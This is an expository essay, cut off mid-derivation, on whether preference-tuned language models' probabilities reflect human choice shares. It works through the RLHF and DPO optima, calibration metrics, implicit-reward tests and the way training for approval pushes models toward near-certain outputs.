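# Can Preference-Tuned Language Models Be Read as Calibrated Predictors of Human Judgment?

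## What it would mean for a model's probabilities to match human judgment

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

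The models behind chatbots are further trained on human comparisons of answers, and people who compare answers often disagree. Suppose 70% of them prefer answer A to answer B. Does a model trained on their choices then produce A about 70% of the time, and could someone work out the 70% from the model alone? Evidence can help answer these questions only once we specify what we mean by "the fraction of people who favour an answer", because the phrase can mean several things.

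### How preference tuning works

A base model has learned only to predict text. Training minimizes cross-entropy, the average of −log p over a very large collection of documents, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) classes this as distribution estimation, in which a perfect result would reproduce the distribution that generated the documents. A base model continues a text, which often differs from answering it. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a base model continues the question "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy.

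Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns a base model into an assistant in three steps. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) established this method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes how they built InstructGPT at OpenAI from the base model GPT-3, with the help of about 40 contractors. In the first step, supervised tuning, they collected written demonstrations of good answers to about 13,000 prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate them.

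Then they fitted a reward model, a language model altered so that it returns a single number, the score r(x, y) of an answer. For each of some 33,000 prompts a contractor ranked between four and nine answers, which gives between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. To connect scores with choices, the method relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one answer being preferred to another depends only on the difference of their scores:

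P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The training loss for one comparison is −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w and r_l are the scores of the winner and loser. Over many votes on the same pair, this loss is smallest when the difference in scores equals the log odds of the choice. For a 70/30 split, that is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss, so a single score can't be converted into a percentage.

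In the last step the model writes answers to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model to raise the scores. Left alone, this process can carry the model a long way from sensible text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already contains the usual remedy, a penalty for moving away from the starting point. The quantity to maximize becomes

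average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training and π_ref the reference model, usually the one that came out of supervised tuning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers drawn from π, and it is zero when the two models agree. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

This problem has an exact solution. Dividing by β and collecting terms turns the objective into a constant minus the KL divergence between π and one particular distribution, so the best π is that distribution itself:

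π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimum π* takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the score. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. For two answers Z(x) drops out, and the odds are

π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) · exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

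For the 70/30 pair, if the reference model produces A and B equally often and β is 1, the optimal model produces A 70% of the time. If β is 0.1, the 7 to 3 odds are raised to the tenth power, and it produces A 99.98% of the time. If the reference model had produced A only 20% of the time, the optimal model would produce A only 37% of the time with β at 1. The final probability depends on the reward, the penalty strength β and the reference model, and only the reward comes from the comparisons.

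The formula gives the distribution that would best satisfy the training objective. A real training run reaches it only if the network can represent that distribution and the optimizer finds it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) states both conditions as working hypotheses. The objective for the main InstructGPT models also included a term for predicting ordinary pretraining text, which changes the optimal distribution somewhat.

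Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the formula above for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x). In a Bradley–Terry comparison only differences of scores count, so the awkward term with Z(x) cancels, and one can train the language model directly on the comparisons with the loss

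−log σ( β · log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β · log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)) )

Each training step raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser. Lambert notes that in practice the probabilities of both answers often fall, but the loser's falls further. The lost probability shifts to other answers, possibly ones that no annotator compared.

Training pipelines are longer than the one used in 2022, and in Lambert's account preference tuning is now one of several stages. Developers add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, and some then train the final model to imitate several specialized ones. Most of the popular datasets for DPO and similar methods now contain another language model's verdicts instead of human ones. A model tuned on such data may have learned what that other model prefers, in which case any human disagreement reflected in its probabilities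 would have come indirectly, through the other model's verdicts.

### Four quantities that come apart

| Quantity | What it is | Sum over the possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Generation probability | Probability that a model produces the answer when sampled | 1 |
| Choice share | Fraction of a stated population that picks the answer from the alternatives on offer | 1 |
| Approval rate | Fraction of a stated population that finds the answer acceptable, taken on its own | Average number of answers a person accepts |
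| Probability of being correct | Chance that the answer is true, given what one knows | 1 if exactly one answer is true |

Generation probabilities cannot equal approval rates in general, because approval rates can sum to more than 1. Suppose someone asks how to deal with a mild headache, and 90% of people accept the answer "rest and drink some water" while 80% accept "take a painkiller". Many people accept both, so the rates sum to 1.7, but the probabilities of two different answers can sum to at most 1. As the last column of the table shows, generation probabilities can equal approval rates only if people accept exactly one answer each on average. Rescaling the rates to 0.53 and 0.47 makes them sum to 1, but approval rates of 9% and 8% would rescale to the same numbers, even though almost everyone rejects those answers.

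Choice shares add up to one, which makes them the more natural human counterpart to a model's probabilities, but they are defined only for a particular set of answers. The Plackett–Luce model, the usual extension of Bradley–Terry to more than two answers, gives each answer y the share exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)), where the sum is over all the answers offered. Xiao and colleagues use the prompt "Please suggest a drink" with coffee and tea as the possible answers. Suppose 60% of people choose coffee and 40% choose tea. Now add a third answer that recommends coffee in different words and that people like exactly as much as the first. Tea drinkers have no reason to change their minds, so tea should stay at 40% while the two coffee answers split the rest, but the formula gives tea only 25%. Scores that reproduce every choice between coffee and tea can therefore mispredict the choice among all three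 answers.

More data of the same kind would not fix this. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes sets of reward models that split on each pair in the same proportions as the annotators. It also points out that pairwise data cannot reveal how people choose among three or more answers. For example, suppose half of one population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, while in a second population all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pairwise comparison splits 50/50 in both populations. But when people pick their favourite of the three, nobody in the first population picks B, while a third of the second does.

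A choice share also describes a particular population, and the populations behind preference data are small and unusual. InstructGPT's contractors had passed a screening test for, among other things, sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure aligns the model with a specific group of people, mostly their labelers and researchers. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every comparison had the same split, that rate would imply a split of about 84% to 16%, so there was disagreement for a model to learn even within this group. To test how far the preferences carried over, the researchers divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the unseen group and 72.4% for the groups in training. The loss was small, but the same company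 had recruited all five groups for the same job.

On the model's side there is a complication too, since people choose between meanings and a model assigns probabilities to strings. Asked for the capital of France, it may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", an example from Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. If these have probabilities of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15, the model's probability for the answer Paris is at least 0.80, although no single string exceeds 0.40. The remedy is to sum over all strings with the same meaning:

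P(meaning k | x) = Σ p(z | x), over all strings z that mean k

Researchers cannot list every string, so they sample many answers and have a second language model sort them by meaning. This is easy for capital cities but harder for opinions, and Wagner and Abend ask where a string such as "probably heads" should go. Multiple-choice questions avoid the sorting because researchers can read the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D directly, but they limit the answers to options that someone else wrote.

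The probability that an answer is correct is also distinct from its choice share. Rafailov and colleagues mention a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer may want a model to be aware of the misconception but would not want the model to assert it in half of its answers. Its choice share is 0.5, but its probability of being correct is near zero.

Wagner and Abend use a coin that lands heads 60% of the time to show that the probability a model should give depends on the task. If the task is to continue a text about the coin, the right probability of "heads" is how often writers put "heads" there, which may have little to do with this coin. If the task is to predict the next toss, the model should say "heads" with probability 1, because any "tails" lowers its expected accuracy. The model should give 60% only when the task is to state the chance of heads, and it should write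 that number in its text. Wagner and Abend recommend this last approach, which they call second-order prediction. Its counterpart for human opinion is a verbalized distribution, the percentages a model writes when asked how a group would answer. A model can generate one answer with certainty and still report a 60/40 split, so evidence about its output probabilities may not hold for its stated percentages. A reward model's predicted choice probability, σ(r_A − r_B), is a third quantity, computed by a different network.

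### Measuring a match

Calibration compares stated probabilities with frequencies over many cases. Take all the answers to which a predictor attaches a confidence of 70%: if it is calibrated, 70% of them turn out right, and the same holds at every other level of confidence. To test this, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and plots the accuracy of each bin against its average confidence. On this plot, the reliability diagram, a calibrated predictor lies on the diagonal and an overconfident one below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it:

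ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|, over the bins m

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers with confidence 0.6, of which 26 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10 in the first bin and 0.05 in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The result depends on the choice of bins. Published calibration figures are scarce. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration result in any of them.

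A model can have a low ECE even if its probabilities don't distinguish between questions. Suppose that 90% of people say yes on half of a survey's yes/no questions, and 10% say yes on the other half. A model that always gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated against the respondents' answers, because half of all answers are yes, but it is off by 40 percentage points on every question. ECE alone would rank this model at the top, even though it is useless for predicting human judgment.

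Proper scoring rules, whose expected value is best when the forecaster states the true probability, penalize this. One example is the Brier score, the mean of (q − outcome)², where q is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 or 0. Lower is better. If 70% of people say yes, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, stating 0.5 or 0.9 gives 0.25, and stating 1 gives 0.30. In the survey above, the model that always gives 0.5 scores 0.25, while one that gives each split correctly scores 0.09. The cross-entropy loss used to train base models and the Bradley–Terry loss used to train reward models are also proper scoring rules.

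When we have the full distribution of human answers to each question, we can compare it directly with the model's. Distributional alignment means that the two are close on each question. The most common measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If people divide 70/30 and the model 95/5, the distance is ½ × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25. With three options, if people divide 50/30/20 and the model 80/15/5, the distance is 0.30. Entropy, −Σ p · log₂ p, measures how evenly a single distribution is spread. An even split between two options has an entropy of 1 bit, a 70/30 split 0.88, and a 95/5 split 0.29. Comparing entropies shows whether the model's probabilities are more concentrated than people's answers, but it ignores which option the model favors, since 30/70 has the same entropy as 70/30.

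Calibration and distributional alignment can also diverge in the opposite direction from the survey example. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) used ChaosNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs on which people disagree about whether one sentence follows from the other, with 100 votes per pair. They built an oracle that outputs the exact human split for every item and scored it in the usual way, counting the majority label as correct. Its ECE was 0.25, because its top answer always matches the majority, giving it an accuracy of 1, while its confidence is only as high as the majority's share of the votes. RoBERTa, an ordinary text classifier, had an ECE of 0.14, so it appeared better calibrated than the oracle. A standard correction that rescales the classifier's confidence cut its ECE to 0.03, but its mean total variation distance from the human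 votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and fewer items than before matched the human split closely.

A claim that a model is "calibrated" should specify what the model is predicting. If 70% of people choose a label, a model calibrated to the vote of a randomly chosen person should assign that label a probability of 0.7. A model calibrated to the majority label should assign it a probability near 1 if it is clear to the model which label the majority chose, however large the minority.

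### What a handful of raters can show

All of these comparisons treat the human split as known. In practice one has the votes of a few raters, and the observed fraction p̂ scatters around the true fraction p. With n raters drawn independently from the population, the expected squared error of a prediction q against the observed fraction is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)/n

The first term is the model's real error, and the second is noise from the small panel, which no predictor can remove. Halpern and colleagues prove a version of this for preference data. For p = 0.7 and n = 5 raters, the noise is 0.21/5 = 0.042, so a model that states exactly 0.7 still appears to miss by about 0.2, the square root of 0.042. With 100 raters, the noise falls to 0.0021.

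Preference datasets are relatively noisy because they have few votes per comparison. The three human-annotated datasets that Halpern and colleagues used average 3.5, 4.0 and 7.56 votes, and they were chosen because most datasets keep only a single verdict. The noise term is the same for every predictor, so on average it doesn't change which of two models scores better, but it does distort their absolute scores. One can estimate the term as p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1) and subtract it, but only if each item has at least two raters.

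Sampling noise also affects other measures. Even a perfect predictor of a 70/30 split has an expected total variation distance of 0.17 from the votes of five raters, and there is no equally simple term to subtract. Entropy estimated from a few votes is biased towards agreement, because five raters from a population split 70/30 are unanimous 17% of the time, which makes the item look undisputed. To account for this noise, Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item, treated that sample as a prediction of the whole, and compared its errors with the classifier's, which reached far higher values. Larger panels reduce only sampling noise. If the raters are all contractors from one firm, a hundred of them give a more precise estimate of how that firm's contractors judge, which may still differ from how other people judge.

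## The case that preference training estimates human choice

Preference tuning begins by training a reward model to predict which of two answers an annotator will choose. Because the training loss is a proper scoring rule, the model's predictions should approach the true share of annotators who choose each answer as the data grow. According to the affirmative view, a preference-tuned language model retains this estimate. Tuning converts rewards into generation probabilities by a known formula, and inverting that formula recovers the rewards.

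### Why a reward should contain the choice share

The reward model can learn the share of people who prefer each response from single verdicts alone, as long as those verdicts come at random from the population and the model has to generalize over many similar pairs instead of memorizing each one.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, treat DPO as the same forecasting task with a different way of computing the score. They prove that if the predictor can be any function of a prompt and two answers, the expected loss is lowest only when the predictor equals the log odds of the true choice share. They also prove that a model whose average loss is within 0.01 of the minimum predicts shares that are off by at most 7 percentage points on average.

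In DPO the score comes from the language model itself. Rafailov and colleagues call β · log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) the model's implicit reward. It is positive if tuning has made the answer more likely and negative if less likely. They also prove that for any reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model, some language model has an implicit reward that differs from it only by an amount depending on the prompt. That amount cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so a tuned language model can in principle represent any pattern of choices that a separate reward model could.

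### Tuning as Bayesian inference

A second argument concerns the reinforcement learning step. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the optimum π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the evidence, and the tuned model approximates the posterior. The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) still includes it.

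Korbak and colleagues argue that the Bayesian part explains why the method works. Reinforcement learning without the divergence term degenerates, while methods that move a model towards a target distribution without reinforcement learning get comparable results. Their account also distinguishes between choosing the wrong target distribution and approximating the right one badly in training.

Under Bradley–Terry, exp(r_A − r_B) is the odds that a person chooses A over B, and the tuned model multiplies its prior odds by these human odds raised to the power 1/β. The update counts the human odds once if β is 1 and ten times if β is 0.1, as though ten independent observations had each favored A by those odds. The result is a proper posterior over texts to produce, but it isn't an estimate of how many people choose A. The opposing view starts from this repetition, but the repetition is reversible,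 which is what matters for the affirmative view.

### Recovering a choice share from a tuned model

Let s be the share of people who choose A over B. In an optimally tuned model, the odds of the two answers are the reference odds times s/(1 − s) raised to the power 1/β. Dividing by the reference odds and raising both sides to the power β gives

s/(1 − s) = [ (π*(A)/π*(B)) / (π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)) ]^β

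Suppose the reference model gave A and B equal probabilities and the tuned model gives them 95% and 5%. Suppose also that β is 0.1, the default in the DPO code printed in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The tuned odds are 19, and 19 to the power 0.1 is 1.34, so the implied choice share for A is 1.34/2.34, or 57%. Reading the 95% as the choice share would overestimate support for A by 38 percentage points.

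The same 95/5 split implies quite different shares under other settings:

| Reference probabilities of A and B | β | Implied share choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.01 | 51% |
| 50% and 50% | 0.1 | 57% |
| 50% and 50% | 0.5 | 81% |
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 95% |
| 80% and 20% | 0.1 | 54% |
| 99% and 1% | 0.1 | 46% |

In the last row, most people prefer B, although the model produces A far more often. Tuning has lowered the odds of A from 99 to 19, and only this change reflects the comparisons. The argument therefore supports reading a transformed probability as the estimate of human choice. The raw probability matches the choice share in special cases, such as when β is 1 and the reference model gives both answers equal probability.

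One has to compute the inputs, the log probabilities of the two given answers under both models, directly because sampling is a poor way to estimate them. With β at 0.1 and an indifferent reference model, a 70% share produces tuned odds of about 4,800 to 1 and an 80% share about a million to 1, so both would look like certainty in a few hundred samples. Small errors in the log probabilities matter little because multiplying by β shrinks them. If the tuned odds are wrong by a factor of two, the implied share moves by less than 2 percentage points.

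The shrinking causes a problem for long answers, though. A 70% share corresponds to a change of 8.5 in the log odds, which is only about 0.03 per token if it comes from one answer of 300 tokens. If tuning shifts the answer's log probability by that much per token for an unrelated reason, such as a general change of style, the formula gives a 70% share even if people have no such preference.

### What the calculation assumes

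The algebra is exact, so any doubt must be about its inputs. One input is the Bradley–Terry model, which requires log odds to add. If 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the model requires that 84% prefer A to C. Real people might split 75/25 on that last pair without their preferences being contradictory or cyclic. No set of scores then reproduces all three splits. The closest fit, by least squares on the log odds, gives 66%, 66% and 79%. Wills and colleagues show that a larger model cannot remove this kind of error, and that the error sets a lower bound on the loss if the scores are bounded and no choice is close to unanimous. They leave measuring the error's size in real preference data to future work.

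The labels also have to be individual votes. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the vast majority of preference datasets either use a single rater or publish only an aggregate verdict. Single raters are fine in principle, but majority verdicts exaggerate the split. If 70% of a population prefers response A, the majority of five randomly drawn raters will favor A 84% of the time, so a model trained on majority verdicts would learn 84% instead of 70%. With larger panels, the figure approaches 100%.

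Even individual votes describe only the people who cast them. Korbak and colleagues point out that most RLHF studies recruited crowdworkers from the United States alone or from the United States and Southeast Asia. Annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time in one project and 63% in another. A pooled share can also hide lasting differences between groups of annotators, which is an objection to using that share as the target.

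Outsiders usually don't know β or the reference model for a commercial chatbot, and sometimes there is no β. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, note that developers don't always use a KL penalty and rarely train to convergence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping once the model has drifted a set distance. A run that stops early also ends up close to its reference model, but it gives no exponent for the formula, and the first four rows of the table show how much depends on that exponent.

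The formula can return a percentage unrelated to anyone's choices if the model was trained by a different method. In the self-distillation that Nicolicioiu and colleagues study, for example, a model learns from a copy of itself that has a correct solution in its prompt. The optimum again multiplies the reference probabilities by a factor, but the factor depends on how much the solution raises the copy's probability of an answer. A milder form of the same problem arises whenever a developer adds other training stages between the reference model and the final one.

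*MixDPO* (2026) argues against using a single β because doing so treats every comparison as equally decisive, regardless of who made it. This objection seems weaker, because the reward difference can still be small when the choice is close and large when one response is strongly preferred.

### Whether tuned models rank answers as people do

The remaining assumption is that training reached the optimum. Chen and colleagues tested something close to this with ranking accuracy, the fraction of pairs in which a model gives the preferred answer the higher probability. Most of the tuned models they examined scored below 60% on common preference datasets. Four open models (versions of Zephyr, Tulu 2, Gemma and Llama 2) ranked 40% to 42% of the pairs in the AlpacaFarm dataset correctly. Using the proportions of raters on each side, Chen and colleagues calculated that perfect training would have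 given 93% to 99% on the same dataset, at the median of the β values they tried.

Length explains part of the poor result. Every extra token lowers an answer's probability, and people tend to prefer the longer answer. Dividing log probabilities by length raised accuracy to 53% or 54%, still far below the 73% to 98% that perfect training would give on that measure. Differences in training data may explain some of the remaining gap, because the four models may not have been tuned on AlpacaFarm's comparisons.

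That excuse doesn't apply to a second experiment, in which Chen and colleagues used DPO themselves to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on a dataset of comparisons from Anthropic, and checked how it ranked the training pairs. By the time the validation loss reached its lowest point, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mainly because the model widened the margin on pairs it already ranked correctly.

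This follows from the loss function, which starts at 0.69 for every pair. If the reference model's log probability for the worse answer is higher by c, the tuned model ranks the pair correctly only once the loss falls below −log σ(βc). For long answers c can easily be 10. With β at 0.1, the loss then has to fall below 0.31, which means the model must predict that people choose the better answer more than 73% of the time. If people actually choose it 70% of the time, even a perfectly trained model will rank the pair the wrong way round.

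*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the tuned model may not favor the preferred answer even at the exact optimum, and concludes that the derivation of DPO fails in such cases. But the formula for the choice share does not require the tuned model to favor the preferred answer. It gives the correct result for the 99/1 row in the table, which is one of these cases, because it divides out the reference odds.

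Low ranking accuracy is thus strong evidence against reading raw probabilities as choice shares. It is weaker evidence against reading the transformed probabilities that way, but it still counts because models at the optimum would have ranked nearly all of AlpacaFarm's pairs correctly.

Training for longer might not help. A pair with only one verdict looks unanimous in the data, and the optimal odds for a unanimous pair are infinite. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO's implicit rewards tended towards infinity. Stopping early prevents this but leaves the model short of the optimum that the formula assumes. Developers also have another reason to stop early. Chen and colleagues found that as training moved Pythia further from its reference model, its ranking accuracy kept rising, but GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred its answers less often.

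### Tests of the implicit reward

Later work tests the implicit reward directly by checking whether β · log(π/π_ref) is higher for the preferred answer. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) report the most favorable result in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained a one-billion-parameter model to tell Hamiltonian cycles (routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start) from other routes. On new networks, its implicit reward picked the right route 99.3% of the time, yet the model could not generate any correct routes. The comparison between tuned and reference probabilities can therefore contain information that a model's own answers don't show, as the affirmative view requires.

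On ordinary preference data the implicit reward did less well. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from the same six language models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on the same comparisons. These came from UltraFeedback, a dataset with verdicts from GPT-4 instead of people. The figures are percentages of pairs ranked correctly:

| Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
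|---|---|---|
| New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| The same answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |

Their explanation is that the implicit reward depends on particular tokens, so a training step that makes one answer more likely can make a paraphrase of it less likely. In a small controlled experiment, they trained models to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using four wordings of each. The implicit reward was right every time on those wordings but only about 2% of the time on paraphrases, which means the preference had in effect reversed. The separate reward model was right on both. This complicates using the implicit reward to estimate choice shares, because people choose between meanings, and the share implied for an answer could change with its wording.

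*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, reports a similar result. The implicit reward of Tulu 3, an open model tuned with DPO, ranked 55.4% of the benchmark's pairs correctly, compared with 70.0% for a separate reward model of the same size. The two models were trained differently, so this comparison is less controlled. The implicit reward may still be good enough for less exacting tasks. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), for example, uses the difference between two answers' implicit rewards to choose which pairs to train on.

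The implicit reward of a single answer also doesn't show how much people like it. In the experiments in *Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), the rewards of preferred answers fell below zero during DPO training, even as their lead over the rewards of rejected answers kept growing. *Cal-DPO* stops this fall by pulling the two rewards in every pair towards fixed values, one half and minus one half. But this also pulls the implied share of people who prefer the chosen answer towards 73% for every pair, whether people were nearly unanimous or almost evenly divided.

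All of these tests score only which answer the model ranks higher, so a low score doesn't by itself show that the model misjudges how people divide. If people split 65/35 on every pair, a model that predicted each share exactly would match only 65% of individual verdicts. But no predictor can be more accurate, on average, than one that predicts the true shares. On new pairs from UltraFeedback, a separate reward model trained on the same data beat the implicit reward by more than 10 percentage points, so the implicit reward cannot have contained the true shares there, even for the judge that supplied the labels.

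## The case that training for approval makes probabilities too extreme

Reinforcement learning scores the answers a model produces. If most annotators prefer answer A to answer B, A gets the higher score every time, and the model gets no extra reward for producing B as often as people choose it. On the negative view, tuning therefore turns a modest majority among annotators into near certainty, and the tuned model's probability of generating the majority's answer is much higher than the share of people who prefer it.

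### Saying an answer and believing it

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) includes a plot in which the model's answer probabilities are a worse guide to whether its answers are right after tuning. The plot shows the probability that the model produces each answer, and tuning changes what that probability means. The plot therefore doesn't establish that tuning damaged the model's estimate of its own uncertainty, or that it taught the model to exaggerate its confidence because raters like confident answers.

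For a base model, the probability of "yes" is an estimate of how likely the text is to continue with "yes". Given the right prompt, it can also estimate how likely "yes" is to be correct, or at least to be the answer found on the internet. Tuning optimizes the model to produce answers that score well, so afterwards the probability of "yes" is only how often the model outputs "yes". Someone who thinks A is 80% likely to be right and B 20% would normally answer "A", or better, "probably A". Answering "B" every fifth time would be less helpful, and people don't take a consistent "A" as a claim of certainty.

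Suppose A is the right answer 80% of the time, and a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Always answering A earns 0.8 points on average, while answering A 80% of the time earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The average score rises linearly with the probability of answering A, so the best policy is to always answer A. Under a proper scoring rule, the best probability to assign to A would be 0.8.

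The KL penalty weakens this effect but does not reverse it. If the reference model produces A 80% of the time, and the average scores of A and B are 0.8 and 0.2, the optimal odds of A over B are 4 · exp(0.6/β). The tuned model then produces A 88% of the time when β is 1, and 99.94% of the time when β is 0.1.

The two probabilities differ even when only correctness counts, as in the calculation above. Rewarding only correctness on yes/no questions is therefore not enough to make them match. One could still argue for a different training objective that would, since a model whose probabilities were direct estimates would be useful.

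With opinions, too, a network may contain an accurate estimate that 80% of people prefer A and still produce A every time, because A always has the higher score.

### From a majority to near certainty

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, calculate how large the effect is at the optimum. Let p be the share of raters who prefer A. When the reward model's scores fit their choices, r_A − r_B = ln(p/(1 − p)), and the formula for the optimal model becomes

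π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) · (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

DPO has the same optimum, so the result covers both methods. Slocum and colleagues put the usual values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, which means that tuning raises the human odds to a power between 10 and 100. In their example, 80% of people prefer A and β is 0.1. The human odds are 4, and 4 to the tenth power is about a million, so the tuned model produces A 99.9999% of the time. The table gives the tuned model's probability of A for other splits, assuming that the reference model produces both answers equally often:

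| People who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

A panel of 100 raters could not reliably tell a 51/49 split from a tie, yet at the lowest β that split makes one answer nearly disappear. Slocum and colleagues similarly conclude that even if people barely prefer one of two synonyms, the optimal model will use it nearly all the time. The table supports this only for the lowest β. At a β of 0.1, a 51/49 preference leads the model to use one word 60% of the time and the other 40%.

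With more than two answers, and if the Plackett–Luce model holds, the optimum multiplies each answer's reference probability by s^(1/β), where s is the share of people who like that answer best. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on how to reduce income inequality in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. With an even reference model and β at 0.1, the minimum wage would get 99.996% of the probability. The leading answer can gain without a majority. With the same reference model and β, if four answers have shares of 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%, the first gets 75%.

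A model like this would be confident whether or not it was right, so Slocum and colleagues predicted poor calibration on factual questions too. The seven-billion-parameter model they tuned with DPO was indeed less well calibrated than the model it started from.

### What the reference model adds

When β is 1, the exponent has no effect, but the reference odds still multiply the preference odds. Suppose people prefer coffee to tea by 60% to 40%, and the reference model suggests tea nine times as often as coffee. The tuned odds of coffee are 1.5/9, so the tuned model suggests coffee 14% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call this distortion algorithmic bias. At β = 1, it disappears only if the reference model gives every valid answer the same probability, which no real language model does.

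Earlier work attributed biased outputs to the reward model, either because a single set of scores cannot represent a divided population or because the reward model overfits a small dataset. Xiao and colleagues instead assume an oracle, a reward model that represents every choice share exactly. The optimal model's probabilities still don't match those shares, because they also depend on the reference model's odds and on β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the reference model. Dropping the penalty makes the mismatch worse, because the optimal model then gives the majority's answer every time, even when the split is 51/49.

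Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case in which the minority's preference practically vanishes from the tuned model. A very lopsided reference model can cause it. Suppose the reference model produces A 10,000 times as often as B. For the tuned model to produce them equally often, the odds that a person chooses B over A must be 10,000 to the power β. That requires 99.99% of people to prefer B if β is 1, but only 72% if β is 0.1 and 52% if it is 0.01. Lowering β reduces the reference model's influence but exaggerates majorities, and no single value removes both errors.

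Such lopsided odds are common. Xiao and colleagues generated two answers to each prompt in a dataset and computed how the reference model divided its probability between them. With both Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B as the reference, one answer usually got nearly all the probability, while the reward model's predicted choices were spread much more evenly. The researchers are unsure of the cause but suspect differences in the answers' lengths.

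If length is the cause, the pattern need not reflect any bias between opinions. A model that recommends coffee and tea equally often could give one short recommendation of tea thousands of times the probability of one long recommendation of coffee, because there are so many long ways to recommend coffee. The totals for coffee and tea would still be equal when summed over all wordings. The experiment is good evidence of collapse between particular strings, but comparing two strings doesn't measure collapse between opinions, which depends on how the reference model divides its probability between meanings.

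Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing the KL divergence with a relative doesn't remove the bias. The KL divergence is one of the f-divergences, which average f(π/π_ref) over answers drawn from the reference model, for some convex function f. For a smooth f the optimum has the form

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · g((r(y) − λ)/β)

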